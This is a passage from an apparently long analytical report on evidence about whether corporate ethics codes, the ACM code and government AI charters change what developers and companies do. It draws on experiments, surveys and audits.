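Kish-Gephart and colleagues also found that, when they held other features of the workplace constant, having a code was associated with slightly *more* unethical choice (a coefficient of 0.10).

A reversal of this kind can occur without codes doing any harm. Suppose 60 of 100 companies with a code punish misconduct, and only 40 of 100 companies without a code do. Where companies punish misconduct, 12% of employees break the rules if there is a code and 10% if there isn't. Where companies don't punish it, the figures are 32% and 30%. Companies with a code do slightly worse in both groups, yet overall 20% of their employees break the rules, compared with 22% in companies without one. In this example, codes look mildly helpful overall only because the companies that write them are also more likely to punish misconduct.

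Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, found a similar reversal in a single large survey. An earlier version, *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009), sets out the steps. Kaptein sent questionnaires to 3,075 people chosen to represent employees of American organisations with more than 200 staff, and 2,390 replied. He asked how often in the past year they had seen, or knew first-hand of, various kinds of misconduct by colleagues or managers, such as making false promises to customers. He asked about other people's conduct because respondents have less reason to flatter their colleagues than themselves.

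About 71% said their organisation had a code. These employees saw less misconduct, but the code accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Kaptein then added other factors one at a time:

| Added to the model | Variation explained so far |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, workplace location and rank | 0.5% |
| Whether a code exists | 2.4% |
| How often the company communicates about it | 5.1% |
| Whether employees find that communication accessible, clear and useful | 16.0% |
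| How many issues the code covers | 17.7% |
| How senior and local managers behave | 30.9% |

Allowing the factors to interact raised the total to about 32%. The steps don't measure each factor's separate importance, because the factors overlap. The number of issues a code covered added less than 2 percentage points when Kaptein entered it after communication, but more than 10 when he entered it before. Managers' behaviour added 13 points even though he entered it last.

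In Kaptein's survey, local managers mattered about twice as much as senior ones. When both scored in the lowest quarter, no other feature of the code made a detectable difference. This is a problem for a government that hopes to reach developers through a document, because it has the least influence over local managers, such as the recruitment programmer's manager, who has promised the client a product by Friday.

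Kaptein's measure of managers may exaggerate this, however. He asked whether managers set reasonable goals, were good role models and would never authorise unethical conduct, but the misconduct that respondents reported could be those same managers' own. An employee who saw a supervisor mislead a customer would report the misconduct and also rate the supervisor poorly, so part of the relationship comes from how the survey measured the two.

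An older experiment by Ford and colleagues (1982), which Kaptein and Schwartz describe, also tested the manager's influence. Respondents imagined that a serious error by their boss had made a break-even project look very profitable in a report, and that the boss asked them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. The researchers told one group that the company's code did not cover such a case, and the other that it gave amnesty to an employee who reported the truth to the boss's superior. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes were not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz objected that the experiment had shown only that the manager had more influence than the code. The objection is fair, but a code that employees set aside whenever a manager wants something else will not stop many biased models from being released.

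In Kaptein's final model, having a code went with slightly more misconduct (a coefficient of 0.05), as did frequent communication about it. There are several possible explanations, for his result and for the 0.10 in the meta-analysis:

- **Cynicism.** Employees may see a code that managers ignore as window-dressing, or as a way for managers to protect themselves if the company breaks the law. The Ethics Resource Center found in 1994 that a code without other support worsened employees' view of conduct at work, while a code with ethics training and an ethics office improved it.
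- **Reverse causation.** Companies may write codes after they have been in trouble. In a study of 492 American cooperatives, such as credit unions, those with a formal ethics policy had more fraud, and so did those with ethics training and monitoring.
- **Recognition.** Employees who know the code may notice misconduct that others would overlook. In that case, more reports of misconduct would be a sign that the code was working.
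- **Statistical artefact.** Employees without a code can't judge how well their company communicates it. Kaptein wrote that he excluded such cases, but his final model covers about 2,195 people, well above the roughly 1,700 who had a code. The small positive coefficient therefore depends on how he handled the missing answers.

Nobody has separated these explanations. The first would be a reason to worry about charters, since a government that publishes principles and then ignores breaches could make developers more cynical. But a coefficient of 0.05 or 0.10 is too small, and too easily explained in the other ways, to show that codes do harm.

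### Official records

All ten results behind Schell-Busey's estimate of how codes affect company behaviour came from questionnaires. A few researchers have used records of lawbreaking instead and found smaller effects.

In the most elaborate of these studies, Mathews (1987) compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980. Companies with codes did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. McKendall and colleagues (2002) studied 108 manufacturers and found no relationship between having a code and committing serious, wilful or repeated health and safety violations. Schnatterly (2003) matched 57 companies convicted of economic crimes with 57 that were not. Codes did not predict which companies had committed a crime, although companies with a code had committed fewer crimes.

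Records include only the violations that an agency detected, and Kaptein and Schwartz point out that companies with codes might be easier targets for regulators. If so, a code could reduce violations without reducing recorded ones. But if codes had a large effect on serious lawbreaking, it would probably have shown up more clearly in the records.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Schiphol, the main airport in the Netherlands. Kaptein and a colleague used the airport's internal register to track damage to company vehicles before and after it introduced a code, and found that damage fell by 25% within six months. Few studies in this field measure observed conduct over time, as this one does. But it covers one employer over six months, and drivers may have become more careful once they knew that management was paying attention. Kaptein and Schwartz warn that measuring soon after a code's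 introduction can overstate its effect, because the first enthusiasm often fades.

It is also getting harder to study whether codes work by comparing companies with and without them. A 2004 study found that 52.5% of the world's 200 largest companies had a code, and a 2008 survey by the accounting firm KPMG found that 87% did. A 2002 American law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, required public companies to disclose whether they had one. The few large companies that still lack a code are likely to be unusual in other ways.

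### Does better wording help?

If almost every company has a code, the useful comparison is between good codes and bad ones. *Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Erwin, 2011) found that companies with better codes performed better on corporate social responsibility. The codes may have caused the better performance, or companies that were already well run may have written better codes.

Experiments on the wording of codes have been less encouraging. In two of those in Schell-Busey's review, a more specific code had no more effect on intentions or behaviour than a general one. In a third, by Laczniak and Inderrieden (1987), a code changed students' judgements of illegal acts only when it specified sanctions.

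These results suggest that governments shouldn't expect much from rewriting their principles in more detail, as South Korea did in 2026. But the experiments mostly concerned familiar kinds of wrongdoing. A sales manager doesn't need a longer definition to know what a kickback is. Detail could be more useful to the recruitment programmer, who may not know whether the model is unfair, although these experiments didn't test that.

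The closest evidence comes from studies of computing staff. Pierce and Henry (2000) asked 356 information technology professionals about nine scenarios of computer misuse, such as looking at confidential material. In six scenarios, those whose companies had a code were more likely to think that their company disapproved, but their own judgements differed from those of people without a code in only one. The professionals seem to have learned what their employer wanted without changing their minds. Knowing what the employer wants could still affect what they do, if they expect the employer to act on its disapproval.

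Harrington (1996) compared a company's general code with one written specifically for information systems. The general code had no overall effect on judgements and only a weak one on intentions, and the specific code did little better. But the general code did influence people who tend to deny responsibility for the consequences of their actions. She concluded that a code makes it harder for them to argue that a problem is someone else's. The data scientists who thought that responsible AI had nothing to do with their own models sound more like Harrington's group than the people Ladd expected to ignore a code. A document that made checking for bias their job might affect them more than a statement that bias is wrong.

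## Does a professional code change what programmers decide?

Programmers had a professional code of ethics long before any government wrote a charter for AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted one in 1972 and in 2018 updated it for the first time since 1992. Like most charters, it is hard to enforce. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) contrasts software engineers with doctors, who can lose their licences for misconduct. Software engineers need no licence, so the ACM cannot stop anyone from writing software.

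The ACM intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) reported what they believed was the first test of whether it does, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

### An experiment with 168 programmers

The researchers began by interviewing colleagues about ethical decisions they had made at work. The interviews suggested that people might not remember such decisions and were uncomfortable discussing them face to face, so the researchers used vignettes instead. They took most of these from questions programmers had posted on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, about matters such as collecting user data, being honest with customers and reporting other people's mistakes. They tested 21 vignettes on nine graduate students and kept 11. Where they could, they chose dilemmas on which the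 students disagreed, because people don't need a code when the answer is obvious.

The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Only 39 of the professionals already knew that the ACM had a code. Each participant read that they had just joined a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned about half to read that the company's culture rested on "strong ethical standards". The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

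The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether students looked at the code, and excluding the two who barely did so did not change the result. They didn't track the professionals, for privacy reasons, so some of them may only have skimmed the short version.

Two vignettes resembled recent scandals. One concerned taking a company's data home on a personal hard drive. The other concerned software that evades official tests, like the program that lowered Volkswagen cars' emissions only during inspections. The researchers labelled the answers A and B, and A must be the choice to write the software. None of the 19 students who recalled the scandal would write it, but 47 of the 63 students chose B.

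| Participants who would... | Students with code | Students without | Professionals with code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Take the data home | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

Few participants would take the data home, so the code had little room to reduce that number. The Volkswagen-like vignette is more informative because 40% of the professionals were willing to write the software. Slightly more professionals were willing with the code than without it, while slightly fewer students were. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

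### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

McNamara and colleagues acknowledged that a larger sample might have produced significant results. Their published counts can be used to estimate how large an effect they could have missed.

If about half of all participants choose a given answer, the standard error of the gap between groups of 49 and 56 is the square root of (0.25/49 + 0.25/56), or 9.8 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true gap. For a study to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual 5% threshold, plus 0.84 for the 80%). For the professionals, that is about 27 percentage points.

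If codes affect individual behaviour as much as Schell-Busey estimates (d = 0.20), the gap in this experiment would be roughly 9 points. The experiment had only about a 15% chance of detecting a gap that size. An 80% chance would have required nearly 500 professionals in each group, about nine times as many as it had.

The researchers corrected for running 11 tests, which made an effect even harder to detect. The correction was sensible, since 11 uncorrected tests of a useless code would quite often produce at least one false alarm. But if the code had changed the answers to only one vignette, it would have needed to move them by about 36 points to be reliably detected.

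On a vignette about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code chose one of the answers, compared with 50% of those without it. That 21-point gap would be statistically significant on its own, but it is not after correction for multiple comparisons. Students' answers suggest that the gap was probably due to chance, since 45% of students with the code and 47% of those without it chose that answer.

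The power calculation describes what the experiment could be expected to detect before anyone took part, but the answers give a narrower range for the Volkswagen-like vignette. Among professionals, the 95% confidence interval for the code's effect runs from 13 points fewer willing to write the software to 24 points more. The results rule out a large effect (d = 0.8), which would have cut the share willing from 38% to about 13%. An effect of 0.2 would have cut it to about 30%, which is well within the interval.

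### What the experiment compared

The control group read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the ACM code adds to a general statement in favour of ethics. If that statement alone made some participants more careful, the experiment would understate the effect of a code compared with no statement at all. The comparison is still useful for charters, because many developers already work for companies that say they have good values.

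The vignettes also describe the problem and offer two actions, so participants don't have to notice that anything is wrong. The recruitment programmer would have to spot the problem unaided. A code could help by making people look for such problems, but an experiment that points the problem out can't measure that effect. Also, none of the 11 vignettes dealt with a biased model.

Participants also had more authority than many developers do. An imaginary lead developer can decline to write the software, but a real one may have to persuade a manager first. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), an analysis of codes as an aid to software engineers, argues that developers should not have to settle every ethical question. It treats whether a company should build a tool at all as a matter of business ethics, to be decided above the development team.

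In NSPE's *The Power of Resisting an Unethical Request* (2025), an article for American professional engineers, a researcher reports often finding that engineers can tell right from wrong but struggle to resist an unethical request from a boss or client. Koetz (2025) found that where colleagues behave unethically, rules reduce people's unethical intentions only if the company backs them with punishment. The fictional company in the ACM experiment had no misbehaving colleagues and no boss making demands. Even if the experiment missed a small effect of the code, that effect might be smaller in a real workplace.

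### From "no evidence" to "almost zero"

McNamara and colleagues reported finding no evidence that the code influences decisions. Their university, NC State, made the stronger claim that it has no influence when it headlined its press release *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*. In the text of the release, one of the researchers said only that they were "unable to find any effect".

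Hagendorff went further, describing the experiment's main finding as that the effectiveness of guidelines or codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change the behaviour of people in the technology industry. But the experiment measured what participants said they would do, and it could not distinguish zero effect from a small but useful one. He also extended a result about one professional code to guidelines in general, including those of governments, which can follow their guidelines with laws.

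A better argument for his conclusion is that following the code was easy in the experiment. Participants had seen it shortly before answering, faced no deadline and lost nothing by giving the ethical answer. If a code barely changes answers in these conditions, it probably won't change many decisions when a client is waiting. This is a good reason to doubt that codes have large effects through persuasion alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that they help people notice problems or argue with a manager, because participants had no chance to do either.

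Hagendorff's wider case doesn't depend on the experiment, because he also argues that companies reward speed, and that engineers receive little systematic education in ethics and have no organisational way to raise concerns. The interviews with practitioners described earlier support much of this.

Later authors have repeated the stronger version of the result. Corrêa and colleagues use it to argue that the industry needs regulation rather than suggestions. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) cites it as showing that codes do not significantly affect professionals' decisions. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with people who build AI systems, so much of this debate still relies on a single study of 168 people.

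### Earlier experiments

McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on a study of business students. Cleek and Leonard (1998), in *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?*, gave 150 students a questionnaire with seven ethical scenarios and concluded that corporate codes did not influence the students' decisions. McNamara and colleagues took their Volkswagen-like vignette from this study, which long predates the scandal.

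Other studies of simulated decisions have been more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, including Hegarty and Sims's kickback experiment, and two that found no significant effect, including Cleek and Leonard's. The studies used different codes and dilemmas, so this count doesn't establish that codes work, but the ACM result is less typical of the research than its frequent citation suggests.

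The main earlier research on computing staff, Harrington's *The effect of codes of ethics and personal denial of responsibility* (1996), covered illegal software copying, breaking into computers, spreading viruses, sabotage and fraud. Codes written specifically for information systems affected judgements and intentions about sabotage. The tendency to deny responsibility was related to every kind of abuse studied, and it mattered much more than whether there was a code. It also made some staff more responsive to general company codes.

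Most of the computer misuse Harrington asked about would be plainly illegal. Several of the acts would also harm the employer, which therefore has good reason to support a code against them. A developer who delays a biased model protects strangers at the employer's expense, so a code may get less support in that situation.

Denying responsibility is easy in AI development, where one company may supply the data, another the model and a third the finished product. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches, cites Widder and Nafus (2023), who found that engineers regard the ethical consequences of their software as too distant from the work they do themselves.

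### An experiment on correcting bias

In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) ran the closest test of whether assigning responsibility changes programmers' intentions about AI. They recruited 263 programmers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and randomly gave each one of two texts. One said that humans direct technology, which makes programmers responsible for its effects. The other said that humans cannot influence how technology develops. They then measured how strongly the programmers intended to correct bias in AI systems.

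Programmers who read the high-responsibility text had significantly stronger intentions to correct bias. The difference came from those who showed more tolerance of inequality between social groups on a separate questionnaire. Programmers who favoured equality had strong intentions whichever text they read.

The text made a difference only to programmers who were otherwise less inclined to correct bias, which is similar to what Harrington found. This is some evidence against Ladd's objection that the people who most need a code will ignore it. A charter that told individual developers that bias was their responsibility might have a similar effect.

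However, neither text was a code or a charter, and the experiment had no neutral group. The text about responsibility may have strengthened some programmers' intentions, or the other text may have weakened them by giving programmers an excuse. A charter would do much less good in the second case, because few developers have just read an essay telling them that they are powerless. The study also measured only stated intentions, and the programmers had no product to delay.

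The experiments differ in how small an effect they could reliably detect. The third column below assumes two equal groups and a single score for each person, which makes the ACM experiment look more sensitive than its separate tests of each vignette were.

| Experiment | Participants | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection (d) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleek and Leonard | 150 business students | 0.46 | Codes not influential |
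| McNamara and colleagues, students | 63 | 0.71 | No significant difference |
| McNamara and colleagues, professionals | 105 | 0.55 | No significant difference |
| Román Almánzar and colleagues | 263 programmers | 0.35 | Stronger intention to correct bias |

None of them could reliably detect an effect of 0.20, so the results of the two studies of codes are compatible with Schell-Busey's estimate.

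### The students who remembered Volkswagen

After the vignettes, McNamara and colleagues invited participants to name any news stories they had recognised. Nineteen of the 63 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had chosen to write the test-evading software, whereas 12 of the other 44 students (27%) had, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). Only one professional mentioned the scandal, too few for the same comparison.

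The researchers suggested that showing developers how their own decisions relate to notorious cases might work better than a code. That is plausible because a news story shows who was harmed and what it cost the company, while a list of principles usually doesn't. But the researchers didn't randomly assign which students knew about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, and those who had refused to write the software may have been more likely to think of the scandal when asked. The vignette also closely resembled the scandal, so students who remembered it already knew how the choice had ended. The result doesn't show that they would connect emissions tests with a biased recruitment model.

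### Rules that programmers write for AI agents

Programmers now delegate much of their coding to AI agents, so some decisions that a professional code is meant to guide are written down as instructions to software. Researchers can study these instructions directly instead of asking programmers what they would do. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao (2026) examined 40,079 files that developers had written to configure coding agents, from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Gao used a language model to classify the text and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. The statements mostly concerned accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability, and were written as concrete rules for the agent.

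Many developers therefore write down rules that overlap with the principles in charters. These rules appeared more often in files for a specific task than in files for a whole project, which suggests that they are easier to write when the work is well defined. But the study didn't compare developers who had read a code or charter with those who hadn't, and many of the rules may be ordinary good engineering. The rules also mainly concern the project's developers and maintainers, whereas public ethics frameworks aim to protect users and society. For example, an instruction to record every change to the code helps the next programmer, but it won't prompt an agent to check whether a recruitment model shortlists fewer women.

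## What do developers say they know and do?

The programmers in the experiments responded to invented situations. Researchers have also asked developers and executives which principles they know, which documents their companies follow and what their teams do in practice. The answers are self-reports, and they depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

### How many have heard of a charter?

The best recent figures for a government charter come from Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). In April and May 2025, the research company surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI in Australian organisations with at least 20 employees. When asked which AI standards or guidelines their organisations had in place, 46% picked Australia's AI Ethics Principles from a list, 43% picked their organisation's own guidelines, and only 6% said they had none.

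This figure is high for a document with no penalties, but respondents only had to recognise the charter in a list. "In place" could mean anything from a release checklist to a link on the staff website. Most respondents were executives or managers, and about two-thirds of the organisations used AI systems that vendors had built. The government department responsible for the principles also sponsored the survey.

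Surveys of people who work more directly on software show more uneven knowledge. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including developers, testers, managers and researchers, in August and September 2024. Product managers and requirements analysts generally knew more about ethics principles than others, while software testers knew less. This is a problem for charters because testers are the people most likely to discover, for example, that a recruitment model shortlists 40 men and 30 women.

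Europeans in the same survey were less familiar than North Americans with most principles and government initiatives. The exceptions were data protection, the right to privacy and the EU AI Act, all matters of binding European law. The high awareness of responsible AI that Deng and colleagues reported in Europe often came from the GDPR, so Europeans may mostly know the principles that their law enforces.

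*Ethics in the Age of AI* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 100 AI practitioners around the world in late 2022 and early 2023. Most were reasonably familiar with the concept of AI ethics, mainly because of workplace rules and policies. The researchers also asked how difficult it was to follow each of Australia's principles. People can answer that without having seen the charter before, so their answers don't show that they already knew about it.

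Some people may also claim to know documents that they don't. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed public-sector workers in several countries about their awareness of named AI guidelines. Nearly 30% of the South African respondents said they knew of all three international guidelines on the list, as well as a framework written for the British government and an American accountability act. Some of them probably did, but others may have wanted to seem well informed. Researchers can check for this by adding an invented guideline to the list and counting how many people say they recognise it.

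It is harder still to find out whether anyone changed a system because of a charter. Fifth Quadrant asked organisations with AI standards or guidelines what they had gained from them. The most common answer, at 52%, was greater efficiency and lower risk. The other options included cost savings, innovation and a stronger brand, but not changing a system or cancelling a release.

### Which documents influence companies?

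Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) allows a comparison between charters and laws. Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders which documents influenced their companies' decisions about responsible AI. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations. None of them were in China.

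| Document | Status | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding EU law | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | Binding EU law | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary management standard | Not offered | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework from a US government agency | Not offered | 33% |
| US executive order on AI | Presidential order | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | Non-binding principles agreed by governments | 21% | 16% |
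| None | | 17% | 12% |

The OECD principles are the closest thing on the list to a charter, and the fewest respondents named them. Respondents named binding laws most often, although companies may also have more reason to mention a law to a researcher. The American framework has no more legal force than the OECD principles, but twice as many companies said it influenced them. It describes how to manage risks step by step, which is easier for a company to turn into a procedure than a statement of values is.

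These answers are probably not very precise. The American government revoked President Biden's order on AI in early 2025, yet slightly more respondents named a US executive order that year than the year before. Some may have had a later order in mind. The answers also don't show what a document changed. A company could count the OECD principles as an influence because a lawyer cited them in a policy that no developer has read.

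The share of companies with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. But the share that considered fairness a relevant risk also fell, from 34% to 30%, and the share working to reduce that risk fell from 29% to 22%. Over the same period, many more companies reported working on inaccuracy. The two years' samples may differ, so the declines could be partly due to chance. Still, companies were clearly paying more attention to some principles in their policies than to others.

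### Claims and concrete practices

The Australian index is especially useful because Fifth Quadrant asked the same people about both principles and practices. For each of the government's eight principles, between 76% and 84% agreed that a statement based on it described their organisation. Fifth Quadrant also asked which of 45 specific practices their organisation had implemented, and no single practice was reported by as many as 50%.

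| Principle | Share who agreed that... | A related practice, and the share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Contestability | People can challenge the AI's use or results through a timely process: 80% | Developed a formal process for challenging AI decisions: 36% |
| Fairness | Robust systems reduce the chance of unfair treatment: 76% | Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias: 41% |
| Accountability | Leaders can be held accountable for the AI's impact: 81% | Gave designated roles responsibility for responsible AI: 25% |
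| Transparency | The organisation can show and explain how its algorithms work: 76% | Developed materials explaining inputs and decisions: 42% |
| Reliability and safety | The AI is designed to be safe and not to harm or deceive: 84% | Tested and validated models regularly and rigorously: 34% |

Contestability gives the clearest comparison, because the statement and the practice describe nearly the same thing. At least 44% of all respondents claimed a timely process without reporting a formal one, even assuming that everyone who reported a formal process also agreed with the statement. Some of those organisations may handle complaints informally, but it's hard to believe that almost half of all respondents have an informal process that works well.

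The other gaps have more innocent explanations. An organisation that buys its recruitment software may trust the vendor to check for bias, and could honestly agree with the fairness statement without reviewing any data itself. People also tend to agree with flattering statements, and may miss items in a long list of practices. An executive may not know what the developers have tested. The true gap could therefore be smaller than the table suggests, but the answers from the least active organisations are hard to explain in these ways. Fifth Quadrant classed 70 of the 418 as "emerging". This group had an average of only four or five practices in place, yet between 63% and 79% of it agreed with each of the eight statements.

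Organisations that had implemented more practices were more likely to have the government's principles in place. Among the emerging group, 27% had them in place, compared with 84% of the 50 most advanced organisations. Fifth Quadrant presents standards as a driver of this progress, but the survey can't show that they caused it. The most advanced organisations were often larger and had used AI for longer, so they had more staff and time to adopt both the principles and the practices. Respondents who overstate what their organisations do will also overstate it for both.

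Changes over time provide little evidence that the charter improved practices. Agreement with most of the eight statements rose between 2024 and 2025, while the average score for practices fell from 44 to 43 out of 100. The score includes half marks for practices that an organisation only plans to adopt. Many organisations had only recently started using AI, which may have held the average down.

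Fifth Quadrant later offered organisations an online self-assessment with a tailored report. Nearly 250 completed it, and Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* gives their average score as 44. The company takes the similarity to the survey average as a sign that the score fairly reflects the country as a whole. But the two groups differed widely on particular practices, so their averages could easily have been similar by coincidence. In the self-assessment, 53% had engaged their leaders on responsible AI, compared with 28% in the survey, while 32% had reviewed their data and algorithms for bias, compared with 41%.

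The self-assessing organisations also rated themselves lower. They scored their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, whereas the survey's respondents scored their ability to design and build a responsible system at 7.4. The questions and the people answering differed slightly, but part of the gap may be because an organisation that wants advice has less reason to exaggerate than a person filling in a 15-minute survey. Finding out which group was more accurate would require inspecting the organisations' systems.

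### What has changed since 2019?

Earlier studies found developers who agreed with ethics in principle but did almost nothing about it. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said that considering ethics was useful for their organisation, but that their development practices did not take it into account.

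The word "ethics" may have made this result look worse than it was. One chief technology officer avoided using it because everybody understood it differently. All five companies were concerned about whether their own developers could see how their systems worked, and three had taken clear action to address this. Those three were acting on transparency, a principle in many charters, without regarding it as ethics. The developers in this study may have understated what their companies do, whereas Australian executives who agree with broad statements probably overstate what theirs do.

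Companies' intentions looked better in a larger survey from 2021 and 2022. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, questioned 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries, in English and Chinese. About 77% said that their organisation considered ethics in its AI processes or developed policies for AI projects. That figure could include companies with a policy and no related practice. The largest group of respondents (29%) were law practitioners, so the result doesn't measure what developers do.

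Khan and colleagues also showed respondents a list of possible obstacles drawn from earlier research. About 82% agreed that people lacked ethical knowledge, 70% that legal frameworks were missing and 69% that there were no bodies to monitor compliance. These answers suggest that people in the field thought principles were not enough at a time when few places had laws specific to AI. But agreeing with a suggested obstacle is easier than thinking of one, so the percentages don't measure how often each obstacle had stopped someone.

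Practice has improved since then, at least in the companies that researchers study. In the early papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many developers had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had were often improvising. Organisations sometimes told practitioners to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. From 2023, many more practitioners described established procedures, and testing had become a habit for some developers. Some companies now include documentation in employees' performance targets.

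Some of this improvement may come from changes in who takes part in the studies. Companies with no AI ethics work to show are less likely to let researchers in, and specialists in responsible AI are easier to find now that companies employ them. A 2024 survey found that a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important than in a 2019 survey, but the two surveys had different samples and designs. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), which tested an ethics tool with practitioners, again found that they acknowledged the importance of AI ethics but didn't account for it in their work.

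There is also little evidence about developers in South Korea, Japan, China or Singapore, whose governments have written some of the most detailed charters. Only nine of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia, and Baldwin and colleagues had 16 respondents there. Several of the Asian studies found technically trained staff who were enthusiastic about technological progress and played down responsible AI. One comparison found that American practitioners worried about data reinforcing racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more hopeful that it would reduce income gaps between regions. Developers in the two countries might therefore look for different problems when applying the same fairness principle.

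### Why agreement doesn't become practice

For *Implementing Ethics in AI*, another early study, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) interviewed eight people in Finland about three healthcare projects. The developers could think of ways their systems might harm people, but had no method for dealing with those harms. Only one team set out to make its algorithms and data transparent, and only that project formally required transparency. The other two teams used components from outside suppliers, which they couldn't fully inspect. One was building a tool to help diagnose memory illnesses, and its developers thought it was enough to make users responsible and tell them that the tool didn't make the formal diagnosis.

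Three projects are too few to prove that formal requirements make the difference, especially since the first team also understood its algorithms unusually well. But the result fits how software teams work. Developers spend their time on what the client or manager has written into the project, which doesn't include a government's principles unless somebody adds them. The recruitment programmer is required to deliver by Friday, and if the contract doesn't mention shortlisting rates, investigating the gap is extra work.

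A formal requirement to test for fairness doesn't always lead to systematic testing. Deng and colleagues found a few studies of fields such as finance, healthcare and human resources, where discrimination and privacy laws already apply. Organisations there often listed fairness testing as a requirement but rarely provided support or assigned people with the right expertise, so the testing remained improvised.

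A review of 38 papers by Pant and colleagues, summarised by Baldwin and colleagues, found that many practitioners were unsure who was responsible for ethical failures and shifted the blame to users or senior managers. McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged up to 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, while those without one averaged 1.8. The scores are self-reported, and a company that takes responsible AI seriously is more likely both to appoint an owner and to score well.

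Formally assigning responsibility for AI governance may not help developers much. Only 5% of companies in the AI Index survey had no business function with primary responsibility for it, yet only a quarter of the Australian organisations had designated roles for responsible AI use. The questions and countries differ, but both findings could be true, because a company can make its information security department responsible for AI governance without telling the recruitment programmer whom to ask about a biased model.

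Developers who recognise ethical problems often can't fix them. Rakova and colleagues interviewed AI practitioners about accountability and found that its absence, along with misaligned incentives, kept them from dealing with ethical problems early. In a 2023 study of software engineers' own ethical concerns, Widder and colleagues found that even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve them. Job insecurity and company incentives limited what they could do. Another study, cited by Baldwin and colleagues, found that 25% of software developers from marginalised groups did not feel empowered to intervene when ethical issues arose. These developers also reported ethical concerns more often, so companies may be ignoring some of the people most likely to notice a problem.

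In the AI Index survey, 59% of executives named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, 48% named a lack of resources, and only 14% named a lack of support from executives. Developers in interviews are more likely to describe pressure from above. Both groups have reasons to blame something other than themselves, and both may be partly right. If the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, teaching developers what a charter means would help considerably, but if it is pressure from above, a charter is more likely to help by giving developers something to show their manager.

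### Surveys when AI agents write much of the code

The job that many of these surveys describe is changing quickly. Baldwin and colleagues finished collecting answers in September 2024, and the newest papers in Deng and colleagues' review date from August 2025. Programmers have since handed much more of their coding to AI agents. An agent may now choose which columns the recruitment model uses, write the model's tests and summarise the results, while the programmer sets the task and reviews the work.

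Surveys of awareness already miss programmers who follow a company checklist without knowing the charter it is based on, and they will miss more if companies put such rules into standard instructions for AI agents. Even a question about practice, such as whether the team tests for bias, may get a "yes" from someone who has never looked at the test.

Findings about organisations probably remain more accurate, because managers still promise clients delivery dates and someone still decides whether to release the product. Coding agents may even increase the pressure to release on time, since a week's delay seems longer when the code took an afternoon to write.

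Companies' controls lag behind their use of AI agents. In the 2025 Australian survey, 37% of organisations used AI agents of some kind, but only 23% of all organisations had specific oversight measures for autonomous or self-learning systems, and 17% of those that later assessed themselves did. McKinsey found that only about 30% of organisations had reached the third of its four levels in governing agents. These figures cover agents in every part of a business, including customer service, so they don't measure how carefully programmers review agent-written code.

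## What do audits find when someone checks?

Unlike surveys, audits can check an organisation's claims against its documents, and sometimes against its systems. The best-documented checks concern governments' own agencies. Governments can give these agencies orders, so if the agencies failed to comply, that would be a bad sign for charters aimed at private companies.

### New Zealand reviews its charter

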